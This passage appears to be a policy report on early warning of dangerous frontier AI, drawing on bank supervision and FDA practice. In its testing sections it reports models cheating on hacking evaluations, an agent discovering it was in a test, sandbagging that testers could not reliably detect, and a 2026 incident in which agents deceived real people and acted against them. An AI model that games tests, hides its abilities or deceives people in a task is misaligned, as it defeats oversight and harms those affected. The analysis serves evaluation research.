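On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after that. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The planned downgrade wasn't final, and the memorandum of understanding was still a draft after more than seven months of work.

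Supervisors had therefore known about serious liquidity problems for 16 months, but they hadn't understood everything they were told. They knew most deposits were uninsured but didn't expect so many customers to leave at once, and they accepted the bank's description of its stress-test shortfall as merely "operational". In January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials thought the liquidity rating might go up or down.

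Much of the delay came from size thresholds. In 2018, the Fed raised the threshold for its stricter programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which postponed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Examiners spent over 40% fewer hours on the bank in 2020 than in 2017, although it was growing quickly. The Fed formed a larger team only after SVB crossed the threshold, and senior officials had discouraged staff from applying the stricter standards early.

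The new team noticed the weak management in late 2021 and considered a downgrade. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and colleagues thought there wasn't yet enough evidence to reverse that rating. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which covers the bank and its parent company, adds that strong profits reassured supervisors. They postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 so they could look at governance and liquidity first.

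Decisions also needed many people's agreement. The San Francisco Fed could formally set ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The memorandum needed contributions from examiners, lawyers and California's regulator, who also waited to see whether the next examinations would add anything. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them.

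The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also criticised the lack of any downgrade before August 2022. Nobody can say whether earlier action would have saved the bank. But supervisors could have ordered it to raise more cash in July 2022, when it first fell short of a federal liquidity requirement, and they had enough information to do so.

An AI regulator could repeat most of these mistakes, and it might have two months to act rather than the 16 the Fed had. Officials may be slow to believe that a model is dangerous if the developer's last one passed every test. Good sales may also reassure them, and they may want one more evaluation before they act.

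### Capture and secrecy

Critics of standing supervision worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Examiners who spend years with one bank may start to see problems the way its managers do, or hope to be hired by it. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. One supervisor told Beim about seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

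SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that senior Fed officials considered removing Becker as they discussed downgrading the bank, but decided against it because his removal might have revealed confidential information.

The evidence for simple corruption is weaker. The Fed's review found no sign of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. The examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where the state agency was short of money and skilled staff. An AI regulator might similarly be lenient with a developer it saw as important to the national economy or to competition with China.

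Agencies can limit capture by moving examiners between firms, having outsiders check their ratings and restricting the jobs they can take after leaving. Senior US examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. In AI, the restriction would also need to cover a developer's rivals, because an examiner who knew its methods would be just as valuable to them.

Because bank supervision is confidential, depositors couldn't know that SVB had 31 open findings, and Congress and the press couldn't ask why the Fed had done so little about them. Supervisors argue that publishing a downgrade could start a run on a bank, and that managers would be less frank if their words might appear in the news. Both arguments weaken once a case is over. An AI regulator could publish its findings a year after a model's release, without the technical details, and let an inspector general see everything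 from the start.

### How US supervision changed in 2025 and 2026

On 18 November 2025, the Fed released new principles that direct its examiners to focus on risks that could materially harm a bank's finances, rather than on faults in procedure or paperwork. Examiners may no longer use vague or overly broad language when they demand that a bank fix a problem, according to Independent Banker's *Fed details new supervisory principles* (2025). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) linked the change to an October proposal by the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to revise how they criticise and punish banks.

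Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the approach was meant to sharpen the Fed's focus, not narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had ordered the SVB review, warned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, updated on 30 April 2026, lists finding significant threats "as early as possible" among supervision's main objectives. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the changes on balance favour banks in both procedure and substance.

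SVB's record partly supports both sides. Only seven of its 31 open findings concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that caused its failure, while at least a dozen concerned computer systems and data. Examiners with a shorter list might have pressed harder on those risks. But the review also attributed the delay partly to a demand for more proof, and requiring examiners to show material harm could lengthen such delays.

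The new principles may also make it harder to criticise managers before their mistakes cost money. Supervisors downgraded SVB for poor management in August 2022, while its profits still looked good. According to Starling Insights' *The History of Supervising Banker Competence* (2025), Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, historians of bank supervision, argue that examiners have long judged bankers' competence and should continue to. AI supervisors would also have to decide whether to criticise poor management early, since a developer can run its tests badly for months before a model does any damage.

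### What an AI version would need

Peter Wills has made the fullest argument for copying this approach. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests that supervision might be the best way to manage AI's risks without stifling innovation. A longer article by Wills, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as giving officials both the power to gather information and wide discretion in using it. That discretion would be useful because written rules for AI soon go out of date, but the article acknowledges that supervisors are sometimes subject to little oversight themselves.

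Supervision would first require a statute giving examiners access without an invitation. They would need a current list of every model in training or internal use, including checkpoints, along with test logs, forecasts and records of which staff can use each model. They would also need to interview employees without a manager present. Because developers have no licence that a regulator could withdraw, the law would have to set penalties for refusing access. It should also copy the banking rule on privileged documents and add a duty of openness like the one in Principle 11.

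The second is technical staff who follow one company closely. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, draws on finance and nuclear power to argue that continuous attention and knowledge of the particular firm matter more than working in its offices. That seems right for test logs, which examiners could read from anywhere. But a resident examiner would also hear what engineers say about a new model before anyone writes it down, and could look at sensitive files without removing them from the building. With either arrangement, an examiner could learn of a jump within days, while a yearly examination would miss most models.

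These people would be expensive. Most US civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, and good AI researchers can earn several times that in industry. Congress has exempted the banking agencies from the federal pay scale, and the OCC covers its costs with fees on banks. An AI agency could use both arrangements. If it placed 15 people at each of five developers, matching the size of the team supervising SVB at the end of 2022, and each person cost $600,000 a year in total, it would spend $45 million a year, four and a half times the budget of the government's testing centre.

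Developers would also need to know that examiners won't leak their secrets. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the most valuable thing to steal, and examiners rarely need a copy. They can run tests on the company's own machines, using accounts that record every action and can't export the files. The agency should keep reports on training methods in a separate, more restricted system, since even a short description could help a rival. Examiners would need security clearance, and those who disclosed secrets should face prison, as bank examiners can for the same offense.

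The secrecy rules need an exception for defenders. If examiners find that a model can break into hospital computers, they must be able to tell the agency that protects hospitals, and that agency must be able to tell the hospitals what to patch. The warning can leave out the company's name and how it built the model.

Finally, somebody has to be responsible for acting on what supervisors find. An AI supervisor's most serious findings could go within 24 hours to a named official, who could have a week to order a response or give written reasons for doing nothing. Silence from other agencies should count as consent. At SVB, a poor rating created a presumption that supervisors would take enforcement action, but nobody had a deadline for taking it.

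## Meetings the firm asks for, as at the FDA

The FDA often first hears of a new product because the company developing it asks for advice, though it also has inspectors who, like bank examiners, visit whether or not the company wants them. In the 2024 fiscal year, companies made about 4,900 requests for formal meetings about drugs and 4,087 requests for early advice on medical devices.

### How a device maker asks for advice

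A device maker that plans to apply to the FDA can first send it a pre-submission, a voluntary written request for feedback. The agency tracks these requests in its Q-Submission programme, and the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) sets out the procedure. The company describes how the device works, what it is for and any earlier dealings with the agency. It then asks specific questions, ideally no more than seven to ten, on three or four topics such as cybersecurity or the design of an animal study. The FDA won't review test data in advance, and it considers its advice most useful before the company has run its tests.

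| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The FDA receives the request |
| By day 15 | Staff check that the request is complete |
| By day 30 | The two sides agree on a meeting date |
| By day 70 | The FDA sends written answers, at least five days before any meeting |
| Around day 75 | The two sides meet, usually for an hour |
| Within 15 days of the meeting | The company sends draft minutes |
| Within a further 30 days | The FDA returns any changes, which become final 15 days later unless the company objects |

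A company satisfied with the written answers can cancel the meeting. If it attends, it shouldn't expect a response to any new information it brings, because staff won't have had time to study it.

Device makers can also ask for an informational meeting, which the FDA aims to hold within 90 days. They tell FDA staff about technology that differs significantly from anything on the market, and the staff mostly listen. This is the closest the FDA comes to a channel designed for private early signals.

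These deadlines are too long for frontier AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff first used it, so the answer to a pre-submission sent on the first day could have come four weeks after the announcement. But the regulator learns of the product as soon as it receives the request, and can start preparing long before it replies.

### Drug meetings and their deadlines

Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement every five years. FDA staff said at a workshop that formal meetings began under the 1997 renewal, with three types. Later agreements added more, and the latest created Type D and INTERACT meetings, according to BIO (2025), a trade group for biotechnology companies.

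The table combines the deadlines in the FDA's current guidance (FDA, 2026) with results from its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

| Type | Main use | Days from request to meeting | Requests, fiscal 2024 | Meetings scheduled on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A stalled project or an important safety issue | 30 | 178 | 79% |
| B | Before the first human trial or before applying for approval | 60 | 1,954 | 80% |
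| B (end of phase) | Between stages of human trials | 70 | 325 | 83% |
| C | Anything the other types don't cover | 75 | 1,534 | 87% |
| D | One or two narrow issues | 50 | 764 | 88% |
| INTERACT | Unusual products at a very early stage | 75 | 181 | 97% |

The FDA missed its goal of 90% for the first four types and beat its goal of 60% for the last two. Type A, which covers the most urgent problems, had the worst record. The device programme did much better, answering 99% of the 2024 pre-submissions on time, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

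Two drug meetings matter most for early warning. The first is the pre-IND meeting, held before the company files the investigational new drug application (IND) it needs to test a drug on people. The second is the end-of-phase-2 meeting, held when mid-sized trials have given some idea of the right dose and whether the drug works, and the company is about to pay for the large phase 3 trials that usually decide approval. If the company asks for advice at this stage but can't supply a summary of its phase 2 results, the FDA will probably refuse to meet.

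The FDA answers many meeting requests in writing instead of holding a meeting. In fiscal 2024, it sent written responses to 1,044 Type B requests and scheduled 829 meetings. Written responses save time, but staff lose the chance to ask about something the company didn't raise. The FDA gives this as a reason to hold important meetings even when its written answers seem sufficient.

### How far the advice binds each side

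A device maker doesn't have to follow the FDA's advice, but if it takes another approach, it should explain why in its application. Following the advice doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA intends to stand by its feedback as long as the application matches what the company said in the pre-submission and no important new safety or effectiveness issue has emerged. Minutes of drug meetings record what the FDA and the company agreed, but these agreements generally aren't legally binding.

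Drug companies can get a firmer commitment through a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the plan for a particular trial within 45 days. Once the trial has begun, the agency can go back on a written agreement only if it finds a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. Companies made only 107 such requests in fiscal 2024.

The FDA's advice is less useful to companies if they doubt it will last. In July 2025, the agency refused to approve three regenerative medicines, and Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates* reported that the agency appeared to be revisiting earlier agreements about accelerated approval. If an AI regulator reversed its advice without a clear reason, developers would soon be less willing to ask for it.

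### Why companies come early

Companies ask to meet early mainly because having a trial rejected costs far more than correcting its design beforehand. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to support a new drug's approval cost $19 million. If a company planning such a trial thinks there is a one in five chance that the FDA will reject the design, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of $3.8 million, and a rejection would also mean spending years on another trial. Asking first takes some staff time and perhaps two months.

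The later review also gives the company a reason to be truthful. If the company describes its device wrongly, the FDA's advice will be about a different product and won't protect the company later. A false description is also likely to come out, because the company must submit its evidence when it applies, and FDA reviewers can reanalyse drug trial results themselves.

Confidentiality makes it safer for a firm to ask for a meeting, because a rival can't find out about an unannounced product simply by asking the FDA. The FDA keeps even the existence of a pre-submission confidential, within the limits of disclosure law. It also generally won't confirm that a company has applied to test or sell a drug unless the company has already said so publicly. FOIA requests can cover meeting minutes, but the exemption for confidential business information still applies.

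### Do companies that meet the FDA do better?

The FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to study why some new drugs win approval at the first review and others need several. The resulting report, *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), covered 77 applications. End-of-phase-2 meetings appeared to help considerably and pre-application meetings less so, but there were too few cases to analyze statistically.

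The follow-up, by Booz Allen Hamilton (2008), covered 185 applications, half of which won approval at the first review. Companies that applied within six months of their pre-application meeting won first-review approval 71% of the time, compared with 39% for those that took longer. A company whose meeting goes well has little left to fix and can apply quickly, while one that hears bad news may need another year, so the gap doesn't show that either meetings or prompt applications cause approvals.

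Better-run companies may also ask for more meetings. Large companies won approval at the first review 58% of the time and small ones 41%, and the larger, more experienced companies made more use of early meetings. They might have outperformed small companies even without the meetings, because they employ people who know what the FDA expects. Pink Sheet's *Pre-IND, End-Of-Phase II Meetings Can Decrease Development Time, FDA Says* reported FDA data that link pre-IND meetings to shorter clinical development, and those data have the same problem.

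A fairer comparison is among applications with a major deficiency. Of these, 40% succeeded at the first review when the FDA had identified the problem before the company applied, compared with 19% when it found the problem during the review. This is some evidence that early discussion helps, though problems that staff can spot early may also be easier to fix.

Approval rates don't show whether the agency learned what it needed to know. The 2006 study found that some serious deficiencies came up only during the review, even though the information might have been available at the pre-application meeting. Booz Allen suggested that those meetings had focused on the application's format instead of the results. Officials can therefore answer all of a company's questions at a meeting and still miss the main problem.

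Companies also ignore advice they have asked for. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Early Meetings Aid First-Cycle Approval If Sponsors Act, Consultants Tell FDA* reports that some went through extra reviews because they hadn't acted on the FDA's recommendations. Dartmouth researchers found that companies often don't seek the agency's advice on phase 3 trials or don't follow it, according to Pink Sheet's *Key To First-Cycle Approval Is To Meet Early And Often*. AI developers with no approval at stake would probably ignore a regulator's advice more often than drug companies, which need the FDA's approval.

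### What companies must report during a trial

The FDA relies on mandatory reports, rather than these meetings, to learn about harm. A company testing a drug on people must report any reaction that is serious, unexpected and reasonably likely to be linked to the drug. It has 15 days from deciding that the reaction qualifies, or 7 days from first hearing of it if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It must also warn all the doctors running its trials of the drug. The company must report animal and laboratory results too if they suggest a significant risk to people, so the duty can apply before the drug has hurt anyone.

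A weakness of the 15-day rule is that the clock starts only when the company decides that a reaction qualifies. The 7-day rule for the most serious cases avoids this by starting the clock when the information arrives. An AI rule could likewise count from the day a test result appears rather than the day managers agree on what it means.

The FDA's definition of "unexpected" is also worth copying. Before a trial, the company writes a brochure for the doctors that lists the drug's known risks. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or if it is more severe than the brochure describes. A general warning that similar drugs cause liver damage doesn't count as listing it. An AI developer could file a forecast of a model's abilities before training and report any result that exceeded it. If the developer forecast that the model would complete 20 of 50 hacking tasks and a checkpoint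 completed 35, the developer would have to report this within days. A vague statement that the model might improve at hacking wouldn't exempt the developer from reporting.

Developers could respond by inflating their forecasts, so the regulator should compare them with later results and question any company that regularly overestimates. It would also have to limit trivial reports. In 2016, FDA staff published an audit of urgent safety reports on cancer drugs and found only 14% of them informative. Companies had much more to lose by reporting too little than by reporting too much.

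### What companies tell the public about refusals

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades, it kept most of these letters secret, so investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, compared 61 of them from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. The letters made 687 separate statements about the applications, and the press releases included 93 of them, or 14%.

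Press releases are short, so even a company trying to be open would leave out many technical points. Other omissions are harder to excuse. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, only 19 had a press release that mentioned it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

The companies had read the letters, so they knew what they were leaving out. An AI regulator that relied on launch announcements could miss equally important facts. But the study doesn't show that companies are candid in private, because the letters contain the FDA's conclusions from evidence the companies had to submit.

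In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for products it had since approved. In September, it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing them. Companies can still ask for advice in private, but they now have a much harder time misrepresenting a refusal. An AI regulator could similarly keep its early conversations secret and publish its conclusions once a model was on sale.

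### An AI version without an approval at the end

American AI developers mostly don't need permission to release a model, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. A regulator therefore couldn't refuse approval later to a developer that ignored its advice, and the developer might never have to submit the evidence that would expose a misleading description of its model. The developer would also choose when to request a meeting and what to discuss. It could ask for help with its safeguards against hacking a week before release and never mention that the model had become much better at biology.

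Developers choose which questions to bring, but officials can partly make up for this by requiring information in return for advice, as the FDA does for end-of-phase-2 meetings. They could require a one-page summary with each request, giving the model's latest scores in hacking, biology and AI research, the scores of the last model the developer reported, and the date staff first used the new one. The regulator would then learn about the biology results even if the developer only wanted to discuss hacking. Some developers would decide not to ask for advice, so the regulator has to offer something they want.

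A safe harbour could protect a developer that asked early and followed the advice. For example, California could promise not to fine a developer under SB 53 for a decision that officials had approved in writing. It should copy the FDA's condition that the advice holds only if the company's description was accurate, so that a developer that hid a bad result would lose the protection. SB 53's fines are small for a large developer, so the promise would be worth little. Protection from lawsuits would be worth much more, but if the advice was wrong, people harmed by the model might get no compensation.

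The government could also buy only models whose developers had consulted the regulator early. This would influence companies that want defence or health contracts, but it would give the government much less power than the FDA has. A drug company can't sell a drug to anyone without approval, while an AI developer that skipped the consultation would lose only one customer.

Companies value faster review when delay is expensive. The FDA rewards work on some neglected diseases with a voucher that shortens a later drug review by about four months. Companies can sell the voucher, and buyers have often paid around $100 million for one. If an AI developer shared its checkpoint results, government testers could prepare in advance and might need only ten of the 30 days Executive Order 14409 allows them. However, the testing is voluntary, and a developer that skips it doesn't have to wait at all.

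The government's power over exports may be the best substitute for approval. Drug companies go to the FDA early to avoid late and costly setbacks, and having to withdraw a model from foreign customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, is a setback of that kind. A developer would have good reason to describe its next model accurately if officials told it in writing which safeguards would let it avoid export restrictions. This would work only if the government applied its export controls predictably.

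An AI regulator could also answer much faster than the FDA because it would have far fewer requests. If five developers each trained six major models a year and asked for two meetings about each, there would be 60 meetings a year, or slightly more than one a week. The first meeting could be when the company approves the training run and the second when it has results from a checkpoint. The regulator could give written answers within 14 days. Device makers can bring insurers to their FDA meetings, and an AI developer could bring in CISA if its model became good at attacking hospitals or power grids.

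## Government testing of models before release

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, can test new AI models themselves, sometimes before release, if the developer agrees. At an FDA meeting, by contrast, officials discuss a product that the company has described and usually tested itself.

### From Bletchley to signed agreements

In June 2023, the British government department responsible for AI policy had one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety testing, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute.

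The promise didn't oblige any company to hand over a particular model. In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before release, but Politico reported in April that most of the leading developers still hadn't given it early access. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access.

The American institute reached its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes had already agreed to test models together, and they published their first joint evaluations that year, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. In the o1 evaluation, the American testers gave the model a set of 40 hacking challenges. It solved 18, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14, a modest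 gain that could partly be luck.

Both reports came out after the models were released, the first four weeks later and the second about two. Any early signal was in what the testers told the companies and their own governments before release, which is still private. Little of this work is public. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, although it had examined the safeguards of 22 models it didn't name.

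NIST (2025) announced plans to turn the American institute into CAISI, and the new centre renegotiated the two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing". On 5 May 2026, CAISI added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day. It had extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

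NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This total isn't a count of early warnings, because the agreements also cover tests of released models and NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations took place before release. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, some before release and some after.

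CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, around the time a presidential order renamed AI "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). It is still the industry's main contact in the US government. NIST also has it assess foreign models and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and both jobs affect its value as a source of warnings. A body that defends the industry overseas may be reluctant to publish bad news about it, which is one reason for a second agency to see the results.

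The British and American bodies still work together. In July 2026, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Early access depends on an agreement with the developer, and the American body's agreements are all with American companies. Testers often can't start on models from other countries until release day.

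### How a test works

Testers first choose which models to evaluate. In its first year, AISI focused on those likely to match or beat the best existing models in general ability. It has to rely on developers to tell it when such a model is coming.

The developer then gives the testers access to a near-final version, usually by letting them connect to its own computers so that the model's files never leave the company. Developers often give the US centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do. AISI can test models with the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, switched off.

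Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given both bodies versions of its systems with different levels of protection, details of how the safeguards worked, and a list of known weaknesses. Testers who know where a filter is weak can spend their time on new attacks instead of rediscovering old ones.

Testing time varies, and NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention a minimum. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with months in the past. Executive Order 14409 now allows US agencies up to 30 days, under a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

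AISI's tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents' abilities, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. The US centre focuses on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its published list of tasks doesn't include the automation of AI research, so a regulator concerned about that would have to request tests of it separately.

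AISI is well placed to tell a capability jump from ordinary progress. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI has given AI models the same hacking tests since 2023. AISI can also compare different companies' models, including unreleased ones, which no developer can do for itself.

The results go to the developer, which decides what to change before release. They also reach other parts of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings feed into its work with national security partners and foreign counterparts. In Washington, the centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. This could save other agencies from having to wait as CISA did for Claude Mythos Preview.

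### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI had early access to that model and published its results on 13 April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

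Each of those challenges tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many. For the second test, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with initial exploration. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

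Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, even with only ten attempts. If Opus 4.6 also had a 30% chance of finishing on each attempt, it would fail all ten only about 3% of the time.

Mythos Preview didn't complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. AISI also said that its ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

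As far as the public record shows, the test didn't reveal a jump that Anthropic had kept quiet about. Anthropic had announced the model six days earlier and called it too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's programme to protect critical software at more than $100 million. Anything AISI told ministers before the announcement isn't public.

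AISI's result was still useful, because some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various hacking benchmarks. By early May, AISI had also tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the ranges. A government could therefore see from one set of tests that Anthropic's claim had substance and that another company's model wasn't far behind, which would have been hard for a regulator to judge from the two companies' announcements alone.

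The April result was soon out of date. On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and officials who relied on the April report would have expected Mythos Preview to fail there.

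### What testers can miss

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's ability. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with more attempts, better instructions or more computing power. The table shows how likely a model is to fail every attempt in a test even though it can sometimes complete the task, assuming the attempts are independent.

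| Model's chance of success on each attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A short testing window does the most harm when an ability is new and unreliable, which is when an early warning would be most useful. A model with a 5% success rate would fail every attempt in more than half of ten-attempt tests, and so look harmless. A criminal who used it against 100 similar networks would still expect to break into five.

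Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In an earlier AISI paper, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, compared with 16 with 100 million. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and testers who do it badly will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. AISI found that raising the limits also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A regulator comparing two generations of models should check that both had the same token budget, and should also ask for a few much longer attempts.

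Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the hidden text by exploiting a mistake in the test hasn't shown that it can break into anything else. Testers have to read the logs to find out whether a model cheated, which uses up testing time that may already be too short.

A harder problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In April 2026, AISI ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, although AISI had tried to prevent this. A model that can do this could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

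AISI has tested ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during testing. In an exercise published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. A weak model and a strong one imitating it gave much the same answers. Briefly training a model on a correct example of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. For a regulator, though, finding the ability matters more than knowing why it was hidden. Testing agreements should therefore allow officials to train the model a little, which chat access alone doesn't permit.

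Testers also run out of hard tests. AISI said in April that ranges without defenders would soon be unable to tell the best models apart. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult range.

### What developers can still choose

Government tests produce verifiable evidence, especially if the testers keep their tasks private. But under a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses which model and version to submit, and when.

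The two Mythos results show how much the version tested can matter. A company could submit an early checkpoint and then improve the model, either because it wanted a reassuring report or simply because engineers usually keep working until release. A model intended only for a company's own staff may never reach the testers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before release would come too late for those risks. AISI also says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

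Testers can make this kind of selection riskier. They can repeat a sample of the tests on release day and ask for an explanation if the public model does much better than the one they received. They can require the company to sign a statement that it has no stronger model in internal use, or to describe any such model. They can also ask the company for its own scores before it sees the testers' scores. If the testers' scores are much higher, either the company's elicitation is poor or it has understated the danger.

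### The incident of July 2026

Testing a dangerous model can cause harm, as AISI learned last summer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which testers compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. The testers gave the models internet access to let them download the tools a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

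On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within an hour they had stopped the test runs and isolated the machines. They found that in ten of the runs, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

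Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. These figures shouldn't be read as rates for either model. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people or watched the runs as they happened. Some instructions also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say whether the agents understood that the people were real or thought these people were part of the test. It plans to have METR review the incident.

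The incident was the clearest case AISI had seen of a model deceiving real people without being prompted to, and AISI discovered it by running the model with its safeguards off. The warning came several weeks after Mythos 5 went on sale, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently reported incidents of their own. The incident still showed that tests designed to measure hacking skill can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for.

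AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Before resuming, it worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tighten control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, begin monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsider how it designs the tests and their surroundings. AISI called this a first phase and said that more work remained.

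Nine weeks passed between the discovery of the incident and the restart. Time horizons grow by about half in that time at the pace METR has measured. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September. The White House had reportedly asked them to keep the models from AISI until US agencies had tested them (Kelly). A government that depends on one laboratory can lose its early warning through a single accident. It could arrange for another country's testers to take over during a pause, but those testers' agreements with the developers would have to allow it, and they would need to use the same tests for the results to be comparable.

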